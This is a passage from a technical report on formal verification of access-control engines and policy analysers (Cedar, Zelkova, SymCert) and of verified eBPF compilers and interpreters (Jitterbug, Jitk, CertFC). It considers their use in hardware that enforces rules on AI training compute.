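The proof also depends on 1,557 lines of assumptions about Java's standard libraries. These lines describe in Dafny what each library function does, for instance that adding one list to another puts the new items at the end, and Dafny accepts them without proof. If a description is wrong, the engine can give a wrong answer even though the proof succeeded. Dafny could also prove any claim, true or false, from two descriptions that contradict each other.

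Dafny's verifier and its SMT solver must also be correct. Lean checks each finished proof with a small kernel, but Dafny accepts the solver's result. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025), in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, point out that no one has proved Dafny's verifier or compiler correct, and earlier researchers found soundness bugs in both, which can undermine a proof's guarantee.

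Each AWS service runs the engine inside its own software, which assembles the request that the engine evaluates. In the talk that Kazuya transcribed, Haught described a service that copies snapshots, which are stored disk images. The service applied a permission to the new copy but not to the original, and AWS has since corrected this.

When a user in one AWS account asks for data in another, both the user's account and the data's owner must allow the request. In Barnett and colleagues' simplified algorithm, the system evaluates policies several times, for both the user and the user's account, and then combines the answers. The function that Chakarov and colleagues specify takes one list of policies and applies the rule that a deny overrides any allow. They do not discuss combining answers from several evaluations, so we can't assume that their theorem covers this step.

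This list could get shorter. Nezamabadi and colleagues built a compiler and a proof-obligation generator for a small part of Dafny, and proved both correct in HOL4, a proof assistant. Their compiler translates Dafny into CakeML, a language whose own compiler is proved correct down to machine code. It handles whole numbers, text, arrays, loops and recursive calls, but not yet the objects the AWS engine relies on. An evaluator for rules like the firmware example might fit within those limits, because it does little more than compare numbers and text.

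## Zelkova and SymCert: proving what a set of rules allows

A correct engine applies whatever rules it receives, including rules that contain mistakes. The proofs about Cedar's model and the AWS engine hold for every policy, so they cannot show that a particular policy permits only what its writers intended. Checking this takes a separate analysis of the rules with an SMT solver. AWS has built Zelkova to analyze the access rules of its cloud services and SymCert to analyze Cedar policies. SymCert comes with a proof that it translates rules into formulas correctly.

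### An update that loses its brackets

Suppose an update to the example rule drops the inner brackets. The new text still parses and passes type-checking, and a fully proved engine would apply it exactly as written. With $n$, $r$ and $v$ again standing for the operation count, region and firmware version, the two conditions are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{old}:&\quad (n \le 10^{11} \lor r = \text{"treaty"}) \land v \ge 7\\
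\text{new}:&\quad n \le 10^{11} \lor (r = \text{"treaty"} \land v \ge 7).
\end{aligned}$$

To find out whether any job can now run on firmware older than 7, an analyst asks the solver for values that satisfy $\text{new} \land v < 7$. When $v$ is below 7, the part in brackets is false, which leaves

$$n \le 10^{11} \land v < 7.$$

Many values satisfy this, including $n = 10^5$ and $v = 3$ with any region, which is a job of $10^{20}$ operations on firmware version 3. The analyst can run that request through the engine and see that the new rule allows it and the old one denies it. The same search finds nothing for the old rule, as shown earlier.

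This search only helps an analyst who thinks to ask about firmware, so it is useful to compare the two versions as well. The analyst searches for a request that the new rule allows and the old one denies, $\text{new} \land \neg\,\text{old}$. If $v \ge 7$, both conditions reduce to $n \le 10^{11} \lor r = \text{"treaty"}$, so they agree. If $v < 7$, the old condition is false and the new one reduces to $n \le 10^{11}$. The update therefore allows every job within the limit to run on old firmware. The opposite search, $\text{old} \land \neg\,\text{new}$, has no solution, so the update blocks no job that was allowed before and changes nothing else. Parties to a flexHEG agreement could run both searches before they approve an update.

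The solver searches every request that fits the schema, including some that should never occur. Cedar's integers can be negative, so it could also return $n = -1$. A job can't perform a negative number of operations, but a counter that overflowed could produce a negative number, and both versions of the rule would treat it as under the limit. Adding `context.ops >= 0` to the condition would close that gap.

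### From AWS rules to formulas

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described Zelkova in 2018. An AWS policy is a list of statements. Each statement allows or denies, names principals, actions and resources, and may add conditions. If $[\![S]\!]$ is the formula for "statement $S$ matches the request", the formula for the whole policy is

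$$\Big(\bigvee_{S \in \text{Allow}} [\![S]\!]\Big) \land \neg \Big(\bigvee_{S \in \text{Deny}} [\![S]\!]\Big).$$

As in the AWS engine, a deny overrides any allow. A statement applies only if the principal, action and resource each equal one of those it lists and every condition holds.

Zelkova's basic operation checks whether policy $A$ is no more permissive than policy $B$. The solver searches for a request that $A$ allows and $B$ denies, written $A \land \neg B$. If there is none, $B$ allows everything that $A$ allows. This comparison can answer a wide range of questions because an analyst can write the desired property as a policy. For example, a requirement might be that people may read certain files only from a university's network. The analyst writes a policy that allows reading from that network and allows all other actions from anywhere. Any policy no more permissive than this one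 meets the requirement.

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues give an example with exam papers. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y has one statement that lets everyone read everything in the folder and another that denies students the answers. Each statement looks sensible by itself. The solver confirms that X is no more permissive than Y, but the converse is false. Under Y, someone who is neither a student nor an assistant can read the answers, because the deny statement names only students.

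Zelkova translates each type of data differently. Most fields are text with wildcards, and the pattern `cs2*/Exam*` becomes "starts with `cs2` and contains `/Exam`". For `ab*bc`, Zelkova adds a clause to "starts with `ab` and ends with `bc`" to exclude the text `abc`, which meets both tests but lacks the two b's the pattern requires. For patterns with a `?` or more than two stars, it uses regular expressions, a standard notation for sets of texts. An internet address becomes a bit vector, a row of 32 bits. The range 11.22.33.0/24 fixes the first 24 bits, so the formula masks out the last eight and compares the rest.

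Each optional field gets an extra true-or-false variable that records whether the request contains it. This variable matters for two message-queue policies that differ only in one operator. The first accepts a message if its source is a particular topic. The second accepts a message if every source listed in the request is that topic, so a request with no source also passes, and anyone can send messages under that policy. Both policies have a wildcard as principal, so a text search for wildcards would flag both or neither, but Zelkova marks only the second as open to the world.

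Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, but a decision in AWS can depend on several. Barnett and colleagues show why separate results cannot simply be combined. Suppose a user's own policy permits reading a storage folder that belongs to another account. The folder might have no policy, or it might have one that permits the user's account as a whole but doesn't name the user. Zelkova's results for this user are the same in both cases, yes for the user's policy and no for the folder's. Yet AWS denies the request in the first case and allows it in the second, because the account may pass its permission on to its users.

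Barnett and colleagues therefore built a layer that joins Zelkova's translations for the different principals into one formula. Amazon uses it to check changes to its organization-wide limits. Before a change takes effect, a tool confirms that the change allows no forbidden access and blocks none that applications need. The median response time across a million requests from several Amazon services was 182 milliseconds. A chip that took rules from several parties would need this kind of joint analysis if one party could delegate permissions to another.

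### Hard queries and unanswered ones

Wildcards make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Known methods can take exponential time in the worst cases. Most real policies are much easier. On a random sample of a million questions, Zelkova answered 99 percent within 160 milliseconds.

A small change to a formula can still turn a quick query into one that never finishes. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues asked whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. A person can work out that none does, since the first pattern requires everything the second does plus one more b. Z3 and CVC4, two widely used SMT solvers, both failed to solve the problem. The team wrote an extension called Z3Automata, which turns each pattern into a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number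 of states, which a program can analyse completely.

Zelkova runs its solvers in parallel and returns the first answer. Among a million queries that had a solution, Z3 was fastest on 959,543, CVC4 on 39,932 and Z3Automata on 525, often where the other two never finished. By 2025 the solvers were Z3, CVC4, its successor cvc5 and a string solver named NFA2SAT. Running them in parallel makes Zelkova faster but enlarges the trusted computing base, because a wrong answer from any one of the four can become Zelkova's answer if it arrives first.

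If no solver finishes in time, Zelkova returns "unknown", and whoever uses the result has to decide how to treat it. AWS's Block Public Access feature, which rejects policies that would open a customer's data to the public, treats a timeout as if the policy were public. This is cautious, but it can lock out legitimate users of a harmless policy. A regime for AI chips would need a similar convention for rule updates that the analysis cannot settle. Rejecting them all would protect against loopholes but could delay an urgent correction. Cedar reduces the problem by keeping its formulas within a decidable fragment of logic, where a solver can in principle always reach an answer, though not necessarily before a deadline.

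### Defining public access

A solver can check whether a folder is public only if "public" is defined precisely. *Block Public Access* (2020) introduces a property called trust safety, which holds when a policy gives access only to trusted principals. The analysis removes the parts of a policy that are limited to trusted entities, such as a named account, and checks whether the rest still allows any request.

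*Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains why internet addresses do not fit this scheme easily. A single company may own millions of addresses and trust them all, but a policy could list hundreds of such blocks and so cover the entire internet. After talking to customers, AWS set the limit at $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, addresses. A policy counts as public if it still allows access from more than that number after the analysis has removed its trusted parts.

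SMT solvers look for one solution and do not count how many there are. D'Antoni and colleagues avoid counting by sorting addresses into groups that the policy treats identically and testing one address from each group. In their example, Alice may connect from any address beginning with 14 or 15, and Bob from any beginning with 20 or 21. A deny statement then blocks everyone at addresses beginning with 14. There are three groups to test:

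| Addresses beginning with | Size of group | Can anyone get access? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | $2^{24}$ | No |
| 15 | $2^{24}$ | Yes, Alice |
| 20 or 21 | $2^{25}$ | Yes, Bob |

The total is $2^{24} + 2^{25}$, about 50 million addresses, so the policy is public. Three tests replace counting every address. The team ran two versions of the method on 700,000 policies with a limit of three seconds each. One version left 13 policies undecided, and the other left 7.

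The proof uses the technical definition of "public", not its everyday meaning, so a policy open to exactly 16,777,216 addresses passes. Customers can also run the test on a draft policy with a function that AWS documents in *CheckNoPublicAccess*.

### Listing who has access

Every analysis so far needs someone to supply a question or an earlier version of the rules. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, describe a tool that needs neither, because it lists who has access and leaves a person to judge the list. Their example policy allows requests from networks a and b and requests from organization 2, but denies requests from network b unless they come from organization 1. The tool summarises it in three findings:

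- anyone on network a has access;
- anyone in organization 2 has access;
- anyone in organization 1 on network b has access.

The tool starts with the broadest description, "any request", and uses Zelkova to check whether it covers some allowed request that no narrower description covers. If so, the tool adds the description to the list. If not, it splits the description by network and by organization and repeats the check for each part. It stops splitting a description once it has added it to the list, so "anyone on network a" appears once and not separately for each organization.

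The list is sound because every allowed request falls under some finding, so a reader who accepts every finding can accept the policy. But the list can also cover too much. For example, "Anyone in organization 2" includes people on network b, whom the policy denies. A more exact list would need exceptions, which make the findings harder to read.

A summary of the rule without brackets would have two lines: any job up to $10^{26}$ operations, and any treaty job on firmware 7 or later. A reviewer who hadn't thought to ask about firmware might well notice that the first line has no firmware requirement.

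### Whether most policies need this machinery

In the talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, Kaushik (2022) concluded that Zelkova's automated reasoning and formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". Kaushik, then an undergraduate researcher and an intern at a cloud-security company, worked on a simplified version of Zelkova based on the published description.

AWS's own figures partly support this. D'Antoni and colleagues class about 72 percent of their 700,000 policies as trivial. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues randomly sampled 1,387 policies in use and kept only 165, because the rest had fewer than ten possible findings. For policies that simple, a careful reader with a few test requests would usually do as well as a solver.

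It is hard to know in advance which policies are simple. The effect of an allow statement depends on every deny statement that overlaps with it, so checking each statement separately cannot show that the whole policy is right. The rule without brackets has only three comparisons, but a reader who assumes the brackets will still misread it. Mistakes can also do serious harm. *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization* (2025) lists several exposures of private data through faulty access control, including the account records of 14 million Verizon customers. It also predicts that administrators will have language models write their policies, which would give them more text to check that no person had thought through. Once the tool exists, skipping the easy cases saves little time, since half of the address checks finished within 3 milliseconds.

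Kaushik's other point, that a verification is only as strong as its specification, is harder to answer. A solver will not flag old firmware unless someone includes a check for it. Version comparisons and access summaries make such an oversight less likely, but a person still has to read the results and recognize what is wrong. Kaushik still encouraged organizations to adopt such tools.

### SymCert: proving the analyser correct

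An analyser can miss a loophole in a policy if its translation leaves out a case, because the solver may then correctly report that the formula has no solution. Torlak notes that tests rarely catch such mistakes. Nobody has proved Zelkova's translation correct, and by Torlak's account it is sound but not complete, so some of the violations Zelkova reports may not be real. SymCert is a set of Lean components for building Cedar analyses, with proofs that the results are sound and complete if the solver is correct.

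To check whether a policy denies every request, SymCert's symbolic compiler goes through each rule much as the evaluator does, but with unknowns in place of the request's values, and produces a formula instead of a result. The formula also records when evaluation would end in an error. A symbolic authorizer combines the formulas for the separate rules according to Cedar's permit and forbid logic. The hierarchy enforcer then adds constraints that parent links contain no cycles and that an ancestor's ancestors also count as ancestors. It adds these only for entities the policy can access, because adding them for all possible entities could make the solver time out. The solver then searches for a solution, and an extractor turns any solution into an ordinary Cedar request with its stored data.

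The main theorem about the compiler says that a formula and the rule it came from always agree. Let $e$ be a Cedar expression, $\hat\varepsilon$ an input with unknowns in it, and $\text{fill}_I$ the operation that replaces the unknowns with the values in a solution $I$. If $\varepsilon$ is the ordinary Cedar input that $\text{fill}_I(\hat\varepsilon)$ represents, then

$$\text{fill}_I(\text{compile}(e, \hat\varepsilon)) \approx \text{eval}(e, \varepsilon),$$

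where $\approx$ means that both sides represent the same result. Torlak first tried to prove this directly in Dafny. The attempt took about 8,000 lines for only part of Cedar, and the proof was fragile and hard to reuse. The Lean version divides the theorem into two simpler properties.

Interpretability means that it makes no difference whether one fills in the values before or after compiling:

$$\text{fill}_I(\text{compile}(e, \hat\varepsilon)) = \text{compile}(e, \text{fill}_I(\hat\varepsilon)).$$

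Reducibility means that when an input contains no unknowns, the compiler simply computes the answer, and the answer is the one Cedar's evaluator gives:

$$\text{compile}(e, \text{fill}_I(\hat\varepsilon)) \approx \text{eval}(e, \varepsilon).$$

With the version $v$ unknown, the expression `context.firmware >= 7` compiles to the formula $v \ge 7$, and then filling in $v = 3$ gives false. If 3 is filled in first, the compiler gets $3 \ge 7$ and returns false immediately. The evaluator also returns false for a request on firmware 3. The last step, chaining the two equations to get the main theorem, takes four lines of Lean. The compiler builds every formula from a small set of functions that have both properties, so Torlak could prove the properties once for each function and reuse the results.

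Besides a correct compiler, completeness required that each reported violation be a request that could exist in Cedar. The solver represents parent links as a function defined for every conceivable entity, but Cedar's stored data are finite. The solver's solution can also be invalid where the enforcer's constraints do not apply. In Torlak's online-school example, a category of courses is its own ancestor. The extractor removes any cycles by keeping the solver's ancestors for the entities that the policy accesses and giving all other entities none. It then discards every entity that does not appear in the policy, the request or the data. Torlak proved that this always leaves a well-formed input on which the policy behaves exactly as it did in the solver's solution.

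"Well-formed" includes the assumption that the stored data contain a record for every entity mentioned. Without it, Torlak explains, nearly every interesting property would fail because of missing records. But Cedar's engine still runs when data are incomplete. So even if SymCert proved that no job runs at an uninspected site, a missing chip record could let one through. Something outside the analysis has to ensure that the records are complete.

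AWS uses five analyses built from these components. Each would have a use in checking rules for chips:

| Analysis | What it establishes | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Denies all | The policy denies every request | Catching an update that would stop all jobs |
| Allows all | The policy allows every request | Catching a rule that no longer restricts anything |
| Implies | The second policy allows whatever the first allows | Testing whether an update grants anything new |
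| Equivalent | Both policies allow the same requests | Confirming that a rewrite changed nothing |
| Disjoint | No request is allowed by both policies | Comparing the rules with a policy that permits only firmware below 7 |

For the update without brackets, the "implies" analysis with the new rule first and the old rule second would return a counterexample such as the job on firmware 3.

SymCert's models take up 2,239 lines and took 158 hours to write. The proofs run to 21,747 lines and took 505 hours, for a total of about 83 eight-hour days. Analyses built on top of it take little work. Modelling all five took 39 lines and less than an hour, and proving them sound and complete took another 512 lines and seven hours. Updating the components for new language features took four days for entity tags and eight for dates and times.

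Torlak tried a demonstration tool on the eight example applications that Cedar's developers publish. The median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, and no application needed more than 7 seconds in total. In three of the eight applications, the tool found probable mistakes, such as a rule that another rule made redundant.

AWS runs a Rust port of SymCert in production. Nobody has proved the port correct. Developers compare it with the Lean version every day by differential testing, which is the same kind of evidence that supports Cedar's Rust engine. The proof also doesn't cover the solver or the 566 lines of Lean that connect SymCert to it.

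### Checking the solver's answers

If the solver returns a counterexample, anyone can check it by running that request through the policy engine and looking at the decision. A guarantee depends on the solver reporting that no counterexample exists, which is harder for others to check because there is no request to run.

Solvers make mistakes. *Once4All* (2025) tested Z3 and cvc5 with automatically generated formulas and found four soundness bugs, which can make a solver report that no solution exists when there is one. In six other cases, a solver returned a solution that did not satisfy the formula. Three of the bugs in Z3 had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

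The remedy is a proof certificate, a record of the solver's reasoning that a separate, much simpler program can check. *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that translates certificates from the solver cvc5 step by step into Lean proofs, which Lean's kernel then checks. A faulty step would fail the check, so users no longer need to trust the solver. The tool usually takes at most ten times as long as faster checkers that nobody has proved correct.

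The tool handles about 200 of the more than 662 kinds of step that cvc5's proofs can use, and leaves the rest for a person to prove. The supported steps cover general logic, equality and common arithmetic, while most of the missing ones are specific to particular data types. Cedar's formulas rely on text, bit vectors and finite sets, so the tool's 2025 version would probably leave gaps in many SymCert results.

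Certificates are further advanced for SAT solvers, which handle only formulas over true-or-false variables. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) describes a tool that turns a SAT solver's certificate into a Lean theorem. It can check the certificate while the solver is still running, so nobody has to store the whole certificate. In one experiment on a geometry problem, the certificates totaled 174 terabytes.

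The designers of a rule language for chips could use this by giving every number a fixed width and taking every text from a fixed list. Any question about a single request could then become a formula over true-or-false variables. The firmware question would need 129 variables: 64 for the operation count, 64 for the version and one for whether the region is "treaty". Each government could check the certificate for a new set of rules on its own computers, without trusting the solver or whoever ran it. It would still need a proof, like the one for SymCert's compiler, that the formula means the same as the rules.

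## Verified eBPF compilers and interpreters: running loaded programs safely

Cedar and AWS rules are data that a fixed engine reads. A rule can also be a small program that a system loads and runs. Linux supports this through eBPF, an instruction set for programs that run inside the operating-system kernel. Thaler's *BPF Instruction Set Architecture (ISA)*, the standards document that defines eBPF, describes it as a way to run untrusted programs in a privileged context. Linux uses it for network filtering, security and performance monitoring. It may also move into hardware. According to *Query Processing with eBPF-Offload on Computational Storage* (2026), NVMe, a standard for storage devices, proposes eBPF for programs that users download onto a drive. A guarantee processor could receive its rule updates as eBPF programs, and its policy engine would then be whatever executes them.

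### A rule as bytecode

eBPF is bytecode, meaning instructions for an imagined processor that software has to interpret or translate. As *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains, this imagined processor has 11 registers and a stack of fixed size, and its instructions cover arithmetic, memory access, jumps and function calls. Here is the example rule in a readable form of eBPF. It assumes that register R1 holds the address of the request and that the program returns its answer in R0, with 1 for allow and 0 for deny.

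```
       R0 = 0                  ; deny unless the rule matches
       R2 = load64 [R1 + 16]   ; firmware version
       if R2 < 7 goto end
       R2 = load64 [R1 + 0]    ; operations, in units of 10^15
       R3 = 100000000000
       if R2 <= R3 goto allow
       R2 = load64 [R1 + 8]    ; region code, 1 for "treaty"
       if R2 != 1 goto end
allow: R0 = 1
end:   exit
```

An eBPF programmer makes choices that Cedar's designers made for all Cedar users. eBPF has no text type, so the program represents the region as a number. eBPF also offers both signed and unsigned comparisons. An overflowed count of −1 would pass the limit check in Cedar, but an unsigned comparison treats it as about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, so it fails.

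When someone submits a program like this, the Linux kernel first runs a safety checker, called the verifier, on it. The verifier rejects programs that might divide by zero, loop without limit or use a register before giving it a value. The kernel then either interprets the bytecode one instruction at a time or passes it to a JIT compiler, which turns it into machine code. Nelson (2025), in *Retrofitting automated verification to systems code by scaling symbolic evaluation*, notes that major Linux distributions have removed the interpreter. Compiled code is faster and better resists attacks that exploit a processor's guesses about which instructions come next. But the compilers are more complex and prone to subtle bugs, and the code they produce runs with the kernel's full privileges.

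### What the compiler must preserve

Nelson, Van Geffen and colleagues (2020), in *Specification and verification in the field*, introduced Jitterbug, a tool for proving such compilers correct. Suppose a compiler turns a bytecode program $P$ into machine code $Q$. A run starts from an input $x$ and draws on a sequence $\nu$ of outside values, such as the results of memory reads and kernel calls. It ends with a return value and a trace, which lists every read and write of shared memory and every call, in order. For every program $P$ that is safe to run, Jitterbug requires

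$$\forall\, x, \nu:\quad \text{run}(P, x, \nu) = \text{run}(Q, x, \nu).$$

The machine code must also preserve certain registers, including the stack pointer, because the kernel still needs their contents. The requirement compares traces because other programs can change shared memory during a run, so two reads of the same address may return different values. The compiler can't prevent this. It can only ensure that the machine code performs the same reads and writes as the eBPF program, in the same order.

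There are infinitely many programs, so a solver cannot check them one by one. Linux's eBPF compilers, however, translate each instruction separately, and eBPF had only 115 kinds of instruction when the team did this work. Write $s \sim t$ if the real machine's state $t$ correctly represents the bytecode state $s$. This means that each eBPF register in use has its value in the place the compiler chose for it, and that the processor has reached the code for the right instruction. The condition on an instruction $i$ is then

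$$s \sim t \ \land\ s \xrightarrow{\ i\ } s' \quad\Rightarrow\quad \exists\, t':\ t \xrightarrow{\ \text{jit}(i)\ } t' \ \land\ s' \sim t',$$

with the same trace on both sides. For a jump, this means that the processor must land on the first machine instruction compiled from the jump's target. The compiler finds that address in a table of offsets. Two more conditions cover the ends of the run: the entry code must set up a state that satisfies $s \sim t$, and the exit code must return the right value and restore the kernel's registers.

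If all these conditions hold, the entry code establishes the match, each instruction preserves it, and the exit code delivers the result, so by induction the whole program behaves correctly. The team proved this once, in Lean, for every compiler that works instruction by instruction. Each compiler then needs only a limited set of checks by an SMT solver, which searches, for each kind of instruction, for any choice of registers, constants, jump distance and starting values that breaks the condition.

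Most of these questions are quick to answer. For the six compilers Nelson checked, the median time per kind of instruction ranged from 23 to 109 seconds. The slowest case, at just over two hours, was loading a 64-bit constant on 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design. The example rule needs this instruction to put $10^{11}$ into R3. The RISC-V compiler can translate this load into 307 types of instruction sequence, compared with six on 64-bit x86 processors. Multiplication and division are also hard for solvers, so Jitterbug treats them as unknown functions with a few stated properties, such as $xy = yx$, which the team proved separately in Lean. If a compiler translates an eBPF division into a RISC-V division, the solver only needs to check that both are the same function of the same inputs.

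### An addition with the wrong upper half

Documentation from uw-unsat, the research group's GitHub account, describes a bug that Linux once had in its eBPF compiler for 64-bit RISC-V. eBPF's 32-bit addition adds the lower halves of two registers and sets the upper half of the result to zero. The corresponding RISC-V instruction, `addw`, fills the upper half with copies of the result's highest bit, so the two agree when that bit is 0. The compiler emitted `addw` without then clearing the upper half, so any sum below $2^{31}$ was correct and many tests would have passed.

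When someone puts the bug back, the solver finds a counterexample in which one register holds 2,147,483,648 ($2^{31}$) and the other holds zero. The sum should be $2^{31}$ according to the bytecode, but the compiled code sets every bit in the upper half of the register to one, so a signed comparison treats the result as −2,147,483,648. If a rule adds two counts this way and denies a job when the sum exceeds one billion, the compiled rule allows a job that the bytecode would deny. No analysis of the rule itself could have revealed this error. The repair adds two instructions, a left shift by 32 places to remove the wrong bits and a right shift by 32 to replace them with zeros.

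An earlier and simpler tool from the same group had found that bug. Jitterbug later found a similar one on 32-bit Arm processors, where the instruction encoding treats a right shift by zero places as a shift by 32. When a bytecode program shifted a 64-bit number right by a constant zero, which should change nothing, the compiled code returned zero. An operation count that passed through such a shift would have become zero and satisfied any cap.

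### Bugs, a new compiler and faster code

To see whether their specification would catch real mistakes, the team reviewed the fixes Linux developers made to five eBPF compilers between May 2014 and April 2020. They counted 82 bugs that produced wrong machine code and judged that the specification would have caught 80. The other two were errors in building the table of offsets, which Jitterbug assumes to be correct.

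The same five compilers, for 32- and 64-bit Arm, 32- and 64-bit x86 and 64-bit RISC-V, still contained 16 previously unreported bugs. One came from a misunderstanding of how far a pair of RISC-V instructions can jump. The instruction manual was misleading on this point and now includes a clarification. The team took about a week to check each Arm compiler and three weeks in total to check the two x86 compilers. They spent most of that time describing what the processors' instructions do.

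Nelson, van Geffen and colleagues also wrote a new compiler for 32-bit RISC-V, which Linux lacked. It has 1,964 lines of C, and its specification adds 336 lines to the shared parts of Jitterbug. *Eliminating bugs in BPF JITs using automated formal verification* reports that development took ten months and that the compiler shipped with Linux 5.7. The specification was still changing during development, and an early version missed two bugs that testing had also missed: an off-by-one limit on how many programs can run in a chain, and a misaligned stack. The team found both once the specification was complete.

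The proofs let the team safely make compiled programs faster, and Linux accepted 12 of their optimization patches. For the new compiler, they also used the solver to search for short instruction sequences that met the correctness condition. It found four-instruction versions of 64-bit addition and subtraction, one instruction shorter than their own. *Kops* (2026) applies a similar idea to operations that eBPF lacks. It adds seven, and ordinary eBPF can express all of them except prefetching (loading data before a program needs it), but only as longer instruction sequences. If a processor has no native version of an operation, the kernel uses the longer sequence. Where both versions exist, a Lean proof shows that they leave the same state as far as the eBPF program can observe. Kops adds 929 lines to the core of the kernel.

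### What Jitterbug assumes

Jitterbug's guarantee covers only safe programs, and it relies on the kernel's safety checker to identify them. That checker has had bugs, and if it accepts a program that divides by zero, the guarantee does not apply.

It also relies on a translation, because Jitterbug cannot analyse C. The team rewrote the five existing compilers line by line in a language that Jitterbug can analyse. A mistake in the rewriting could hide a bug, and someone has to repeat the work whenever Linux developers change the C code. For the new RISC-V compiler, the team generated the C from the version they had proved correct, but nobody has proved the generator correct.

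According to the documentation, Jitterbug can check entry and exit code only on 32-bit RISC-V, and only to a limited extent. For the other compilers, the proofs therefore cover single instructions and do not establish the theorem about whole programs. The model also leaves out the processor's instruction cache and memory permissions, so the kernel has to handle both correctly. A compiler that rejected every program would pass, much like the deny-everything engine that satisfied Cedar's theorems, so the team uses ordinary tests to check that the compilers accept what they should.

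Work from 2026 addresses two of the weak points. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified proof checker inside the kernel for BPF programs that carry their own proofs. On a chip, whoever submits a rule would do the hard work of producing its proof, just as whoever runs a SAT solver does the hard work of producing a certificate.

The other weak point is the definition of eBPF, because every proof here depends on a correct description of what each instruction does. In *Formalizing the Linux eBPF Core ISA*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2026) use Rocq to define all 153 sequential instructions that the Linux kernel supports. Their definition is executable, and running it on Linux's official tests exposed mistakes in their first version. They also found new bugs in Linux and proved the soundness of one part of the safety checker's analysis, which tracks what is known about the individual bits of a value.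 They do not prove any compiler correct, but future proofs can start from their tested definition. Variants of eBPF need their own definitions. The Solana blockchain uses a variant in which some instructions behave differently, and Yuan and others formalized it in Isabelle, along with its compiler for 64-bit x86.

### Jitk: from written rules to assembly code

Jitterbug starts from bytecode, so it does not cover mistakes in turning a rule into bytecode. An older project, *Jitk* (Wang, Lazar and colleagues, 2014), covers that step too. It is a verified replacement for part of Seccomp, the Linux feature that restricts which requests a program may make to the kernel. OpenSSH, a remote-login program, uses Seccomp to limit the damage if an attacker takes over one of its processes. OpenSSH's filter allows the process to ask for the time, refuses attempts to open a file, and kills the process if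 it makes a request that no rule mentions.

Developers usually wrote such filters in classic BPF, eBPF's simpler predecessor. Jitk lets them write a list of rules instead, and its main theorem is that if Jitk accepts the rules, the system enforces them. The proof has three parts. One compiler turns the rules into bytecode without changing their meaning. The bytecode is unchanged after being packed into bytes and unpacked on its way into the kernel. A second compiler turns the bytecode into assembly code, also without changing its meaning, with the help of CompCert, a C compiler proved correct in Rocq.

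Jitk also has its own proved safety checker. Classic BPF allows only forward jumps, so a program cannot loop, which let the team prove that every accepted filter finishes. They also proved that every accepted filter stays within a fixed amount of stack memory. While working on the proofs, they found that they had miscalculated several jumps and forgotten to check for division by zero.

The implementation is 520 lines of Rocq, with another 420 lines of specification and 2,300 of proof, not counting CompCert. With it, a million time requests under OpenSSH's filter took 691 milliseconds, versus 771 with Linux's interpreter and 460 with no filter. Loading the filter took 21 milliseconds, compared with 1 for Linux, because the kernel had to start a separate program to compile it. That delay would hardly matter for rules that change every few months.

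Jitk's proof ends at assembly code, which an unverified assembler then turns into machine code. Jitterbug's proof extends to the machine instructions. Jitk also depends on Rocq's translation of the compilers into the OCaml programming language, and on OCaml's compiler and runtime.

JitSynth removes the need to write a compiler by hand. The user supplies an interpreter for the bytecode, another for the target processor, and a mapping between their states. The tool then searches for a correct translation of each instruction. The eBPF compiler it generated for RISC-V avoided all the known bugs in Linux's compiler, but the programs it compiled took 1.82 times as long to run on average as those compiled by Linux's.

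### A proved interpreter for very small devices

A guarantee processor might resemble a microcontroller, the kind of small chip found in sensors and appliances, more than a Linux server. *Minimal Virtual Machines on IoT Microcontrollers* (Zandberg and Baccelli, 2020) presents rBPF, an eBPF interpreter for the microcontroller operating system RIOT. Adding rBPF to a simple networked application increased the memory it needed by less than 10 percent, while adding an interpreter for WebAssembly, a richer bytecode, doubled it.

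Microcontrollers often lack hardware that keeps programs out of each other's memory, and they are too small for a safety checker like Linux's. rBPF therefore checks risky operations while a program runs. Before each memory access, it checks that the address is in a region the program may use, and stops the program if it isn't. These checks slow the program down but require much less trust in whoever wrote it.

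*Femto-Containers* (2022) describes CertFC, a verified version of its eBPF interpreter. The developers first defined the interpreter in Rocq and proved that the programs it runs cannot access memory outside their permitted regions. They then wrote a second Rocq version, structured like a C program, and proved it equivalent to the first. They used a tool to translate the second version into C, then loaded the C code back into Rocq and proved that it matched. Because of this last step, which Jitterbug lacks, CertFC's users need not trust the tool that generated the C.

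CertFC's proof extends down to its C source code, using CompCert's definition of C's meaning. Compiling that code with CompCert would extend the result to assembly, while any other compiler would become part of the trusted computing base. In its developers' benchmarks, the verified interpreter ran faster and used less memory than the unverified one. Yuan, Lion and colleagues added a verified optimization in *Making an eBPF Virtual Machine Faster on Microcontrollers*, and a Rocq-verified JIT compiler for the same virtual machine followed in 2024.

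### Interpreter or compiler on a guarantee processor

An interpreter is a single program, so one proof about it covers all the bytecode it will ever run. A proof about a JIT compiler has to cover both the compiler and the machine code it generates, and it needs a detailed model of the processor. Nelson's group found how hard this can be when they started a verified compiler for 64-bit x86 in 2015. They wrote the compiler itself in machine code to keep the trusted computing base small, had to reason about low-level details in both the compiler and its output, and suspended the project after two years.

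Compiled code is worth that effort if decisions are frequent. In the OpenSSH test, Jitk saved roughly a tenth of a microsecond per request compared with interpretation. That saving would matter in a kernel that handles millions of requests a second, but not in a guarantee processor that decides whether a training job may start. If the processor had to inspect every message between chips, a compiler could become the better choice, and *SafeJIT* (2026) presents a JIT engine verified down to machine code.

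The security problem that led Linux distributions to drop the interpreter would probably matter less on a guarantee processor. The problem arises when a processor executes instructions speculatively and attackers can load their own programs. A guarantee processor could use a simpler design without speculative execution and accept only rules that the parties had approved. Its designers could also allow only forward jumps, as in classic BPF, since the example rule needs no others. With that restriction, Jitk's developers needed just 350 lines to prove that accepted programs always finish.

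## CompCert: a proved compiler and where its bugs were found

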